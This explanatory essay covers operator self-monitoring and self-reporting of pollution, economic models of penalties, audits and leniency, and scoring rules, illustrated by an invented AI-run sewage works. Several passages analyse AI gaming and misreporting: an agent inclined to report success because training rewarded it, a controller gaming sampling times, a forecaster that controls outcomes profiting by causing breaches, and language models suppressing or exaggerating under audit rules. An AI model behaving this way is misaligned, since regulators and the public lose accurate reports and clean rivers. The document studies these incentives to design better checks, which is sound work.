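# Honest reporting when AI systems monitor conditions that they or their operators affect

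## Who measures, who reports and who gains

Governments in Europe and the United States let companies measure much of their own pollution. A factory or sewage works measures what leaves its chimney or pipe, or hires a laboratory to do so, and sends the figures to a regulator, which uses them to judge whether the site has kept to its permit. The company runs the process being measured and gains when the figures look good. AI systems now do part of this work. Companies that build AI have similar incentives when they publish results about their own systems.

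An AI system at a sewage treatment works might do three jobs. It sets how much air the blowers push into the tanks, where bacteria need oxygen to turn ammonium, which harms fish, into nitrate. It estimates how much ammonium is leaving through the outfall. At the end of the month, it drafts the report to the regulator on whether the works met its limit. The blowers use electricity, so the operator, which runs the works and gains from a favourable reading, wants to use as little air as the permit allows.

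This treatment plant is invented, but engineers are building its parts. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) presents a model that forecasts ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and dissolved oxygen over the next 12 to 36 hours, so that a person can compare two aeration plans before a shift. Researchers at NTU in Singapore set out to use machine learning to estimate the quality of the water entering and leaving an industrial plant in Tokyo, eventually aiming for autonomous operation. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection* describes a project to test machine-learning control of disinfection at full scale.

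### The steps of a reading

The operator is involved in most of the seven steps between the water in the outfall and the regulator's judgment of it.

| Step | What happens at the works | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Ammonium in the outflow rises or falls with the incoming sewage and the air supply | The operator, through the AI's settings, within what weather and households send down the pipe |
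| Sample | Someone fills a bottle at the outfall, or water runs past a fixed probe | The operator or a firm it hires, under the regulator's rules on time and place |
| Instrument | A laboratory analyses the bottle, the probe gives a signal, or the AI estimates a value | The laboratory for bottles; the operator for probes and estimates |
| Calculation | Software turns signals into averages and discards readings that it flags as faulty | The operator and its software supplier |
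| Record | A database stores the results | The operator, unless the law demands storage that it cannot edit |
| Report | The AI drafts a statement of compliance and a manager signs it | The operator |
| Decision | The regulator accepts the report, asks questions, inspects or prosecutes | The regulator |

English rules concentrate on how samples are taken. According to *Monitoring and operator self-monitoring*, a statement by the trade body Water UK, water companies must sample at random intervals on different days and at different times, send the bottles to independent accredited laboratories, and give the staff who run the works no notice. But the operator still controls the condition being measured. An investigation by The Observer, which the Society of Environmental Journalists relayed in *Water Firms In England ‘Passed’ Pollution Tests That Were Never Carried Out*, found works where the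 outflow had stopped on sampling days, in some cases for only a few hours. A stoppage does not prove intent, since a works can run dry for ordinary reasons, but the regulator's rules let companies record these "no-flows" as compliant whatever the cause.

Chimney monitoring has the same weakness, because a laboratory can measure emissions perfectly while the plant runs at half load on its cleanest fuel. In *Use of Self-Monitoring and Reporting of Air Emissions on Compliance Assurance*, Garcia, Ruggeri and Grácio (2024) drew on answers from 31 experts in 12 countries for IMPEL, the network of European environmental authorities. Garcia and colleagues see a conflict of interest that puts all the data in doubt if only the operator vouches for the load and the fuel, and they want the laboratory to collect its own evidence. In Serbia the operator supplies the information on raw materials, fuel and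 capacity, while in Germany the laboratory must verify the operating conditions and state whether it measured at maximum emissions.

The calculation gets less public attention than the sample and may deserve more. For continuous monitoring instruments, Garcia and colleagues advise authorities to find out what the original data were and how the software processed them, and to make sure that no readings are deleted, even automatically, as "out of normal conditions". In Finland, process information systems store the measurements and do the calculations, so that the operator cannot change them on its own.

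At the invented works, the AI's ammonium estimate controls the blowers and also goes into the report. An error in the estimate therefore affects the treatment as well as the report, unlike an error in a laboratory test. Suppose the limit is 5 milligrams of ammonium per litre and the estimate runs 2 milligrams too low. The controller reduces the air until the estimate settles at 4.5. The true figure is then 6.5, so the works is in breach while the report shows compliance. Comparing the controller's data with the report would not reveal the error, because both use the same estimate. To detect it, someone has to analyse water from the outfall by another method.

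### Self-monitoring, self-reporting, auditing and inspection

Garcia and colleagues define self-monitoring as systematic measurement or sampling by the operator, either periodic or continuous, using methods that the permitting authority sets in a binding plan. The operator can contract out this work. In most of the countries they surveyed, an accredited outside laboratory takes the periodic measurements under contract to the operator, while the operator usually runs the continuous instruments and an outside laboratory verifies them.

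Self-reporting is the operator's duty to send the results to the authority in a set format and at set times, with its own reasoned judgement of whether it complied and an account of what it has put right. A company that measures well can still report badly, but the English debate tends to treat measuring and reporting as the same thing. Defra's *Coverage of Operator Self Monitoring* (2023), a statement by the UK environment department, uses "operator self-monitoring" to mean the process by which companies notify the Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, of breaches of their permits, while Water UK uses the same term for routine testing of treated sewage. The difference matters when something goes wrong. Companies must send notices of pollution incidents "immediately", but when Hand and Hoddinott, reporters for the radio station LBC, analysed more than 20,000 notices from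 2022 to 2025, they found thousands of long delays that better sampling would not have prevented.

A third-party auditor is an outside firm that measures or checks the operator's compliance. The operator often chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the operator as a customer. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. Third-party auditing and self-monitoring can overlap, since a laboratory that the operator hires to sample its chimney is an outside firm, but its work counts as self-monitoring.

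Official inspection also covers more than taking measurements. The definition in the European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive, as Garcia and colleagues quote it, includes site visits, measurements of emissions, checks of internal reports and verification of self-monitoring, so long as the authority or someone acting for it does the work. An official who reads the operator's spreadsheet at a desk is therefore inspecting, so the public can learn little from a count of inspections about how many readings anyone repeated. An unannounced repeat measurement by an independent body is called a backcheck, and backchecks are much rarer than inspections.

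### Why regulators rely on operators' data

The plainest reason for letting operators do the measuring is the number of sites. European authorities oversee thousands of installations and, according to Garcia and colleagues, lack the staff to measure them all even where operators would bear the cost. Many sites do not get a visit every year. In East Devon Watch's *River pollution goes unspotted under flawed testing* (2023), an Environment Agency spokesman similarly defended the English system, saying that in practice only the water companies can monitor on this scale. The spokesman also appealed to the "polluter pays" principle, under which the company, not the taxpayer, bears the cost of control.

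Access is another reason operators do their own monitoring. The chimney or outfall is on the operator's land, a continuous instrument has to stay there all year, and somebody on site has to clean and calibrate it. The operator also knows what the plant was burning or treating at the time, and a concentration is hard to interpret without that information.

US oil and gas regulators rely on operators for figures on emissions, spills, well pressure and gas output. For *Regulators rely on fossil fuel industry data. How often is it wrong?*, published by E&E News, Webb (2026) sent questions to 21 state and five federal agencies, and 12 states and three federal agencies answered. Texas has 131 field inspectors. New Mexico, the second-largest oil-producing state, has 18, while Michigan has 30, although New Mexico produced 238 times as much crude in September 2025. Louisiana inspects its riskiest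 wells every year and its least risky about once every five years, so a false entry about a low-risk well could stand for years before a state inspector visited.

Webb's answers do not show how much of the data is false. Texas has referred 81 cases of false data for enforcement since 2020. Utah and Virginia said they had never encountered one, and Oklahoma and Louisiana had not kept count. A regulator that seldom repeats measurements will seldom catch false ones, so a count of zero could equally mean that the industry is honest or that it is unchecked.

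Regulators have other ways to check operators' data. Most of the states that answered Webb require operators to attest that their data are accurate, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can demand records to verify a site's compliance. In England, as Defra pointed out, the Environment Agency also takes its own measurements and makes unannounced visits. Water UK says the number of inspections more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. Even so, the British government has decided that the public will not trust the present arrangement. Defra's *A New Vision for Water* (2026) commits it to replacing operator self-monitoring with "Open Monitoring", with more automation, public data in near-real time, and third-party assurance among the options. In November 2026 the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, in *Reforming the water sector* (2026), still asked for "sufficient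 verification of data supplied by companies", and the government had not yet presented the bill that would start the reforms.

Water UK also wants self-monitoring scrapped, but it points out that the new monitors companies will place in rivers, upstream and downstream of the outfalls, are not precise enough to check ammonia against the strict limits in permits. Someone will still have to take samples at the outfalls, even if this is no longer called self-monitoring.

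### Four ways a record can mislead

Most wrong entries are probably mistakes. The regulators and experts whom Webb interviewed describe typing errors and blank fields as far more common than deliberate falsehood. At the treatment works, slime on a probe or a misplaced decimal point would be enough to produce a wrong entry. Honest errors should occur in both directions, but those that put a reading above the limit tend to be corrected sooner, because a manager who sees such a reading sends someone to check the probe. Nobody has a reason to check a reading that is comfortably within the limit. As a result, a works whose staff are all honest can still end up with a record that overstates its compliance.

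Selective measurement can hide breaches of a limit even when every reading is correct. For example, say the limit for ammonium is 5 milligrams per litre, and the level is 3 on 20 days of a 30-day month and 9 on the other ten. If the operator takes four samples on different days chosen at random, the chance that all four pass is about 18%. If the operator picks the days, the chance can be 100%.

Falsification makes the record differ from the true condition, as when someone dilutes the sample, resets the instrument or types in another number. An operator can also change the conditions themselves, but only for the test. If the operator turns up the blowers on sampling days and turns them back down the next day, the ammonium falls for the test and an honest laboratory reports it accurately. Some changes for a test are legitimate. Several European countries require measurement at full capacity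 or in the worst permitted case, which is harsher than an ordinary day. The problem arises when test conditions are easier than usual and the record does not mention it.

These problems need different checks. A second analysis of the same bottle will expose an invented laboratory result and many honest errors, but it will confirm a reading from a day the operator chose carefully or added extra air. Sampling on other days will expose the choice of day. To catch the extra air, the sampler has to arrive before the operator can react, and an automatic controller may react quickly.

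### Three roles for AI

When an AI system serves as the operator's instrument, it estimates or measures a condition in the outside world. The operator gains from a low figure. It also chooses the software's training data, settings and next recalibration date, so the operator can bias the result without altering any readings. At the invented works, the software also affects the condition it measures, because it runs the blowers. This can produce misleading data without anyone intending it. If engineers tune the controller to keep the sampled readings low, and some signal in its inputs tends to precede a sample, the controller may come to supply more air at just those times. Verification is straightforward in principle, because anyone with permission to enter can take a water sample and test it for ammonium. The Tokyo project similarly compares its estimates with field measurements.

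An AI agent that reports on its own actions is harder to check. Its report covers what it did, such as which aeration plan it chose, whether it ran the calibration test, and why it left out a batch of readings. The operator still gains from a favourable report, but the agent may have its own bias towards one. If reports of success scored well in training whether or not they were true, the agent will tend to report success. It can alter the condition it monitors, and often the log as well. Much of what it reports leaves no trace in the river, so a checker needs records that the agent could not write to, or has to repeat the task.

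The operator can also be deceived, as has happened with human contractors. In 2024, oil companies told the state of Colorado that their consultants had falsified data about pollution around old wells. One of the companies, Chevron, told Webb that its contractor had hidden the fraud from Chevron too. A company that hands its reporting to an AI agent runs the same risk, and the regulator then depends on the agent's report to the company as well as the company's report to the state.

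In the remaining role, an AI system checks other parties' data. Garcia and colleagues expect authorities to need automated processing, including AI, to assess the volume of reports that operators send, and to pass early signs of a breach to inspectors. Who gains depends on who runs the checker. A regulator wants to find breaches, though each false alarm takes up a day of an inspector's time. An operator that screens its own reports before sending them may be more interested in learning what will pass. Although the checker cannot change the ammonium in the outfall, the operator can change the data the checker receives, and if it learns which patterns raise an alarm, it can avoid them. Software of this kind finds figures that disagree with one another or with past experience, so it will miss an invented record that is consistent with both unless it also has readings that the operator did not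 produce.

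## When penalties, audits and leniency make honest reporting pay

Suppose the manager of the invented sewage works discovers that the AI's ammonium estimate has been too low, and that the works was over its limit all month. Nobody outside the company knows. The manager can tell the regulator and take the penalty, or sign the usual statement of compliance and hope that nobody finds out. Economists have modelled this choice since at least the 1980s. *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) described a firm whose regulator could not fully enforce its pollution standards or its reporting rules. Models of this kind assume that a company cares only about money, so they leave out conscience and professional pride, which surely matter to some managers.

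### When reporting costs less than silence

Let r be the penalty for a breach that the operator reports, and F the penalty for one that the regulator discovers after the operator kept quiet. The detection probability is p. Reporting costs r for certain. Silence costs F with probability p and nothing otherwise, which comes to pF on average. So the operator reports when

r ≤ pF.

If the probability of being caught, p, is 0.2 and the penalty, F, is $500,000, silence costs the operator $100,000 on average, so it will report if reporting costs no more than that. If reporting costs $120,000, the operator will stay silent, but the regulator could change that by raising F to $600,000 or p to 0.24.

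A p of 0.2 is plausible. Louisiana inspects its least risky wells every five years, which gives roughly that chance of an inspection in any one year. If inspectors miss a quarter of the breaches, p falls to 0.15 and the most an operator would pay to report falls to $75,000. The r in the inequality also has to include the fine and everything else that follows from a report, such as repairs, lawsuits from neighbours and extra inspections.

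### Why a discount need not weaken deterrence

A regulator can lower the penalty for firms that confess without encouraging more firms to pollute, as Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, a firm commits a harmful act if its benefit is at least as large as the expected penalty, which is pF without self-reporting. If the regulator offers to accept r = pF from any firm that reports, a violator expects to lose exactly as much as before, so the same firms break the rules. But the regulator no longer has to inspect the firms that have confessed.

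For example, suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 plants, 200 of them in breach, and inspects a random fifth at $5,000 a visit. Without self-reporting, it makes 200 visits for $1 million and catches about 40 violators, who pay $500,000 each, or $20 million in total. If r, the penalty for a self-reported breach, is $100,000, all 200 violators report and pay the same $20 million in total. The regulator then inspects a fifth of the other 800 plants, which takes 160 visits and costs $800,000. Self-reporting saves it $200,000, and the expected penalty for a violator is still $100,000.

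Violators also replace an uncertain penalty with a certain one, which a risk-averse company will welcome, and early reporting of a toxic spill lets the clean-up start sooner. But the arrangement depends on those 160 visits. If every violator confesses, inspectors will find nothing year after year, and a finance ministry may well decide that the visits are unnecessary. If it cuts them, p falls and violators stop confessing. Kaplow and Shavell also note that if inspectors sometimes make mistakes, the only firms punished for false reports will be innocent ones, because the guilty have already reported themselves.

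Handling confessions also costs money. In the example, each confession saves the regulator $1,000 in expected inspection costs (a fifth of $5,000), but the regulator must now collect a penalty from every violator instead of one in five. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the scheme saves money only if collecting a penalty costs less than $1,250. That may be realistic for a standard fine on a routine breach, but probably not for a case that involves lawyers.

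Arun Malik's 1993 model of self-reported pollution includes such costs. As Heyes (2000) summarises it in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, pollution depends partly on chance, the regulator's measurements are noisy, and auditing and punishing both cost money. Malik found that when firms must report, the regulator needs to audit them less often but has to punish them more often. The example above has the same pattern, with 160 inspections instead of 200 and 200 penalties instead of 40. Whether society gains from required reporting then depends on the relative costs of audits and punishments, the accuracy of the measurements, and how much abatement the regulator wants.

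There are also reasons to set r below pF. A report can be useful in itself, as when it warns people not to drink contaminated water, whereas Kaplow and Shavell treat it mainly as a way to save on inspections. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* (Evans, Gilpatric and Liu, 2009) models firms that choose how much of their emissions to report when audits are imprecise. Suppose a factory pays $20 for each tonne it reports and $200 for each further tonne that an audit reveals. The chance of an audit is 0.2, and the audit's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 150% of the true figure. By the paper's formula, the factory reports all its emissions. If the charge rises to $30 a tonne, it emits less but reports only 75% of what it emits, and above $40 it reports nothing.

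The regulator therefore has to trade truthful reports against lower emissions. According to Evans and colleagues, if disclosure has no value of its own, the charge should be so high that nobody reports and fines are the only deterrent. If disclosure removes all the harm, the best charge is zero, with very few audits. Drinking water is closer to the second case than ammonium in a river is, because people can act on a warning but fish cannot.

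Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences*, also argued for lower penalties. They asked why so many firms comply with pollution standards when the expected penalties are low. When they added self-reporting and enforcement powers to the standard model, they found that lower fines for non-compliance could increase compliance. This is probably because firms facing lower fines are more willing to report breaches, which the regulator can then order them to fix.

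### What a false claim is worth

An operator usually submits a statement of compliance because it gets something for it, such as a renewed permit or a contract. Let V be the value of having a false claim accepted, and L the loss if somebody finds out. The false claim brings in V with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so on average it is worth (1 − p)V − pL. An operator that admits non-compliance gets nothing. Honesty is at least as good when

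p(V + L) ≥ V.

The condition on p is the reporting inequality with different labels. In the earlier example, an operator that hides the breach saves $100,000 if nobody finds out. If somebody does, it pays $400,000 more than it would have paid for reporting. In units of $100,000, V is 1 and L is 4, so p has to be at least 0.2.

The required p depends on V, which regulators do not control and may not know. If admitting the breach would lose the company a $2 million contract while L stayed at $400,000, p would have to be about 0.83, and no regulator inspects that often. One solution is to tie the penalty to the gain. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) mention in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that China's export-control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. At those multiples, a detection probability of 0.1 to 0.2 is enough to make the expected fine equal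 the turnover.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, derived this condition, with an extra term for the cost of writing an explanation, and tested it on two GPT-4.1 agents under three sets of payoffs. A "Trader" proposed trades and made checkable claims about their purpose and risk. A "Risk Manager" audited the claims with probability 0.3 and approved or rejected each trade.

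| V | L | Detection probability needed for honesty | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.0% |

Bańka and Chudziak's results do not really support their conclusion that audits restrain deception even when the temptation is high. In the first two rows, an audit rate of 0.3 was too low to deter a payoff-maximising trader, so such a trader should have lied freely, but GPT-4.1 rarely did. With V = 1 and L = 2, bad approvals stayed below 1% even without audits. Apparently, GPT-4.1 was either honest for some other reason or never worked out how much it could gain by lying.

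### When the threat is weaker than it looks

The F in a statute can be much larger than the F an operator expects to pay, because a regulator cannot collect more than the company owns. If the invented works belongs to a subsidiary with assets of $150,000, silence costs it $30,000 on average, even if the statutory fine is larger. If reporting costs $100,000, it will not report unless p rises to 0.67. Companies can limit their exposure this way deliberately. Heyes cites work by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found evidence that large US corporations put their environmentally riskiest activities into wholly owned subsidiaries with few assets. Unlike penalties that developers apply in training, a fine for an AI agent's false report falls on the operator, because the agent has no assets.

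Companies also contest penalties. Heyes quotes William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, as saying that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. If lawyers typically halve the fine, F drops to $250,000 and an operator will pay at most $50,000 to report honestly. Raising the nominal fine may not help, because a bigger fine justifies spending more on lawyers. In a model by Nowell and Shogren that Heyes reviews, a higher fine can increase illegal dumping, while making legal disposal cheaper reliably reduces it.

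Operators may also have the wrong idea of p. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason why people fail to report even when it would pay them. Another is that some do not know they have broken a rule, perhaps because they don't realize that a chemical they use is on the regulated list. Others know that their own chance of being found out is low. This last group is the most troublesome, because the breaches they keep quiet about are the hardest for the regulator to find. Suppose p is 0.3 for half the operators and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 0.2, so the regulator sets r at $100,000. The first half report, but the second half do not, because silence costs them only $50,000.

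An operator can also act to lower p. Heyes describes a firm that adds clean but redundant equipment, so that an inspector is less likely to pick the one illegal outlet among twenty legal ones. Another firm might buy the surrounding land to keep remote sensors at a distance. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections make such concealment more attractive, while more thorough ones make it less attractive. He therefore recommends fewer but more thorough inspections than the standard theory does.

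Finally, the inspector may take bribes. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) includes corruption among the complications that the basic theory leaves out. An operator facing a $500,000 fine saves money by paying any bribe below that amount. If the inspector will accept $50,000, staying silent about a breach costs the operator $10,000 on average. A higher fine still deters to some degree because the inspector can demand a larger bribe, but the breach stays off the record.

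### Which reports to check

Sending inspectors only where a report shows trouble undermines honest reporting, though it is the natural choice for a short-staffed regulator. For an operator with something to hide, the relevant p is the chance of a check after a clean report. If inspectors visit only the sites that admit to breaches, that chance is zero, and the operator does better by hiding a breach than by reporting it, however small the penalty for a reported breach.

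Kaplow and Shavell worked out how often a regulator should check reports when breaches differ in seriousness. If the penalty is r for the reported breach and R for the most serious breach, the regulator should check the report with probability (R − r)/(F − r), where F is again the most an operator can be made to pay in total. For example, if F is $500,000, R is $100,000 and the penalty for a reported minor breach is $40,000, the regulator should check about 13% of reports of that breach.

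| What the operator reports | Penalty on reporting | Share of such reports to check | Average cost to an operator that is hiding a serious breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | $0 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Minor breach | $40,000 | 13% | $100,000 |
| Serious breach | $100,000 | 0% | $100,000 (the operator has told the truth) |

Clean reports need the most checking because every violator would like to send one. Nobody falsely confesses to the worst breach, so those confessions need no checking for honesty, though someone still has to make sure the breach gets fixed. Reports of minor breaches need some checking, since an operator might admit to one to divert attention from a larger breach.

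Real compliance records give some reason to doubt clean reports. Heyes points out that agencies usually classify a source as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. That estimate is very old and may not reflect today's plants, but it shows how much recorded compliance can differ from actual compliance.

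Das and colleagues solved a more general version of the problem, with benefit offices and lenders in mind. Claimants can make claims of different value, and the agency decides in advance how often to audit each kind. It picks a ceiling u on what a lie may be worth, and audits each claim with probability

(payment − u) / penalty.

The agency does not audit claims that pay less than u. In an example from Das and colleagues, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the agency audits high claims with probability p, someone entitled to the low payment gets 1 by telling the truth and an average of 2 − 4p by lying, so lying pays more when p is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4, the claimant is indifferent. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent people do whatever is worst for the agency, so it should audit slightly more than a quarter of high claims. The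 agency's payoff per claimant is 0.25 at the threshold and almost 1.9 just above it. The agency audits no low claims, because nobody gains by making one falsely. In environmental regulation, the claim that pays best is a claim of compliance.

The result for an agency with a fixed budget is more worrying. With 1,000 claimants and the same payments, if the agency can afford no more than 250 audits, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone makes the high claim, however the agency allocates its audits. Liars reduce one another's risk of being audited. When 1,000 high claims share 250 audits, each faces at most a one-in-four chance of an audit, which is too low to deter anyone. An inspectorate that copes well with a few dishonest operators could therefore fail completely if dishonesty became normal, even if it kept all its inspectors.

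An agency that is short of money may have aims other than truthful reports. In *Optimal Enforcement Policy and Firms' Emissions and Compliance with Environmental Taxes*, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo model an agency that wants to minimise emissions. It does best by concentrating on the firms that are easiest to monitor and those that gain least from polluting. Every firm then evades some of its emission tax unless the monitoring budget is very large.

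Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how the choice of checks affects honesty in language models in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked models to answer a question and then say how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. A verifier can test such a statement by changing one part, three times in their experiments, and seeing whether the answer changes. Each test costs money, so the verifier cannot test everything. It scores the report by its squared error, a scoring rule that normally rewards the truth.

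When a verifier has a limited budget, testing only the parts that a model reports as important gives the model a reason to report influential parts as having no influence. Three trials give only a rough estimate, so even a truthful report loses some points whenever the verifier tests it, while a part reported as having no influence goes untested and loses nothing. Zhang and colleagues used measurements from 4,000 cases to calculate the best response of a perfectly calculating agent. Under this rule, the agent reported only 63.1% of the parts truthfully and set the other 36.9% to zero. When the verifier chose its tests without regard to the report, the agent reported every part truthfully. Reserving just 10% of the budget for such tests, without increasing the total, brought truthful reporting back to about 98%. A bonus for each part reported as important did not work, because the agent then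 exaggerated parts that had no influence.

Five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families nearly always chose to suppress under the first rule and to tell the truth under the second when the researchers showed them a table of the expected payoffs. The effect was much weaker without the table. The study identifies the incentive and shows that current models follow it when someone spells it out, but it doesn't show that they discover it by themselves.

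The 10% figure should not be carried over to factories. It was enough because the calculating agent had little to gain from silence, only the few points it would otherwise lose to a noisy test. An operator hiding a $100,000 breach has far more to gain. With F at $500,000, every clean report must carry a 20% chance of a check to make the operator come forward. But factories, too, need some checks that don't depend on what the operator has reported.

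A regulator could instead discourage silence by refusing any claim that it cannot check. Bańka and Chudziak's Risk Manager did this with borderline trades. Although all of those trades were within the limits, the Risk Manager approved at most about 9% of them when the Trader gave no checkable claims, compared with more than 96% when the Trader gave them. Such a rule gives operators a strong reason to document what they do, but it also punishes honest operators that cannot provide documentation.

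### What happened when regulators offered leniency

In the early 1990s, some American companies that audited themselves and told the authorities what they found received large fines for problems regulators might never have detected. The best-known case involved the brewer Coors in Colorado. Several states responded by letting companies keep the results of their environmental audits out of court. In 1995 the EPA adopted its Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that discover, disclose and correct their own violations.

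Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether facilities that disclosed violations were really policing themselves. They found that regulators assumed so and moved enforcement effort away from these facilities. This trust seems to have been justified on the whole, since they also found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. In the 2008 version of the study, the improvement was a reduction in abnormal events that released toxic pollution.

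In that earlier version, Toffel and Short also separated the facilities by their past record. They found strong evidence of both effects, fewer toxic releases and less scrutiny, among facilities with clean records, but no such evidence among those with more problematic records. So disclosure was a good sign mainly at facilities that regulators already had reason to trust.

The facilities also chose whether to disclose, so companies that had already decided to clean up may have been more likely to do so, in which case leniency did not cause the improvement. A facility that is inspected less often also tends to have fewer recorded violations, even if its behavior hasn't changed. Counts of toxic releases are less affected by this problem, though companies usually report those themselves too.

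Another doubt concerns what companies disclose. The EPA listed a 26% rise in the number of companies disclosing violations as a highlight of 2002. But Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that most violations disclosed under the Audit Policy were minor, and that they more often concerned reporting and paperwork than emissions. This may be because most violations are minor. The reporting inequality suggests a more worrying explanation. An official can easily notice a missing form later, so p is high and the company does better by disclosing it, while an unrecorded discharge leaves little trace. If regulators also relax after any disclosure, a company can reduce scrutiny of a serious violation by disclosing a minor one. These studies don't show that companies did this on purpose, but the possibility is a good reason to keep inspecting facilities that have disclosed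 only minor violations.

Some researchers would go further than leniency and pay operators to disclose. ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) describes work by Peng Sun of Duke University, who found that the most efficient scheme offers a reward that shrinks as time passes between inspections. Kaplow and Shavell had noted that rewards for telling the truth might improve on their own scheme, but set them aside because they ran contrary to actual practice. A reward makes r negative, so even an operator that expects never to be caught has a reason to report. But if an operator earned more from reporting a leak than the leak cost it, it would have a reason to let the pipe deteriorate.

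## Paying for accuracy when the reporter can change the outcome

Fines and audits deter false reports. An operator or a regulator could also reward accuracy by asking for a forecast and paying more the closer it is to the actual outcome. This works for an outsider who can only watch, but it can go badly wrong when the forecaster also controls the outcome, as the AI at the hypothetical sewage works does.

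### Why the truth pays for an observer

A proper scoring rule is a payment for forecasts under which stating one's true probability gives the highest expected pay. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has lower expected pay. A common example is the quadratic score,

1 − (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an outside engineer thinks the works has a 30% chance of breaching its ammonium limit tomorrow. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.51 if the breach happens and 0.91 if it doesn't, which averages 0.79. A forecast of 0.1 averages only 0.75.

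In general, if the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

1 − (f − p)² − p(1 − p).

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use this split to explain what goes wrong later. The first deduction is for error, and it is zero when f equals p. The second, p(1 − p), is for unpredictability. The engineer can't change it, so the best forecast is p. As Boeken and colleagues point out, McCarthy explicitly stated the condition in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event.

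### When the forecaster runs the plant

For an AI, "pay" means the reward that its training teaches it to maximise. If the AI that controls the blowers also makes the forecast, it can change p and so reduce the deduction for unpredictability.

| Air supply | True risk of a breach | Honest forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far more than usual | 1% | 0.01 | 0.9901 |
| Usual | 30% | 0.30 | 0.79 |
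| Almost none | 99% | 0.99 | 0.9901 |

The score rewards a near-certain breach as much as near-certain compliance. Since supplying air uses electricity, even a small penalty for power use in the AI's reward would make the breach more rewarding. An AI that can make only small changes may also score better by increasing the risk. If the risk is already 60%, raising it to 70% lifts the expected score from 0.76 to 0.79, while lowering it to 50% reduces the score to 0.75.

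None of this involves a false report. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would show an excellent record, with a breach following about 99 of every 100 forecasts that the AI made at 99%.

People face the same temptation. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied experts who can act after making a forecast, such as a worker who delays a project so that it finishes on the date they predicted. Some prediction markets now take bets on wildfires (Paddison, 2026, *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*), and a bettor could win by starting a fire.

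Sometimes the buyer wants predictability. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, considered workers who forecast when they will take a photograph. In one example, a worker who forecasts an 80% chance of daytime earns 4.85 for going in the daytime and 1.21 for going at night, so she goes in the daytime even on a cloudy day, when she would otherwise have no preference. Oka and colleagues showed that the value workers lose by distorting their choices is never more than the largest possible score. If the payment for accuracy is small, workers can therefore lose only a little value this way, but the damage to a river may be much larger than the payment.

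### When the forecast itself changes the risk

A forecaster can also influence an outcome without touching any equipment, because people react to forecasts. Researchers call a forecast performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. A published warning of a bank run, for example, can help to cause one. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analysed an expert who knows how each possible forecast would change the true probability and picks the forecast with the highest expected score. They treat a forecast as honest if it matches what the expert believes after making it.

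Suppose the staff at the works see the AI's forecast, and for every 10 percentage points it rises, they take precautions that cut the true risk by 5 points. A forecast of 30% leads to a true risk of 30%, so it is honest, and it scores 0.79. But a forecast of 35% leads to a true risk of 27.5% and scores 0.795, the highest score available. The AI scores best by exaggerating the risk, which in this case helps the river. If the honest forecast were 70%, the best-scoring one would be 65%, with a true risk of 72.5%. The AI would then score best by understating a serious danger, and the staff would take fewer precautions.

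Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, including cases where only one honest forecast exists and the world dampens the forecast's influence. If the reaction to forecasts varies randomly and smoothly, an honest forecast short of certainty has zero probability of scoring best. For the quadratic score with two outcomes, the error is at most the strength of the reaction times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example, this limit is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points, which equals the gap between 35% and 27.5%.

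Changing the scoring rule helps only when there are two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly people react to the report. Some rule can then make the error as small as the designer likes, but the stakes have to vary absurdly. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. With three outcomes, such as low, medium and high ammonium, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

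These theorems concern a forecaster that works out the effect of its own forecasts and exploits it, which a trained model may not do. Developers can also train a model in a way that doesn't reward this. They fit each new version to the outcomes that followed the previous version's forecasts, and treat those outcomes as fixed. In the first example above, a forecast of 50% leads to a risk of 20%, a forecast of 20% then leads to 35%, and the sequence settles at 30%, the honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that such training leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. I expect it to help much less with an AI that learns to run the blowers by trial and error, because that training rewards actions for their effects.

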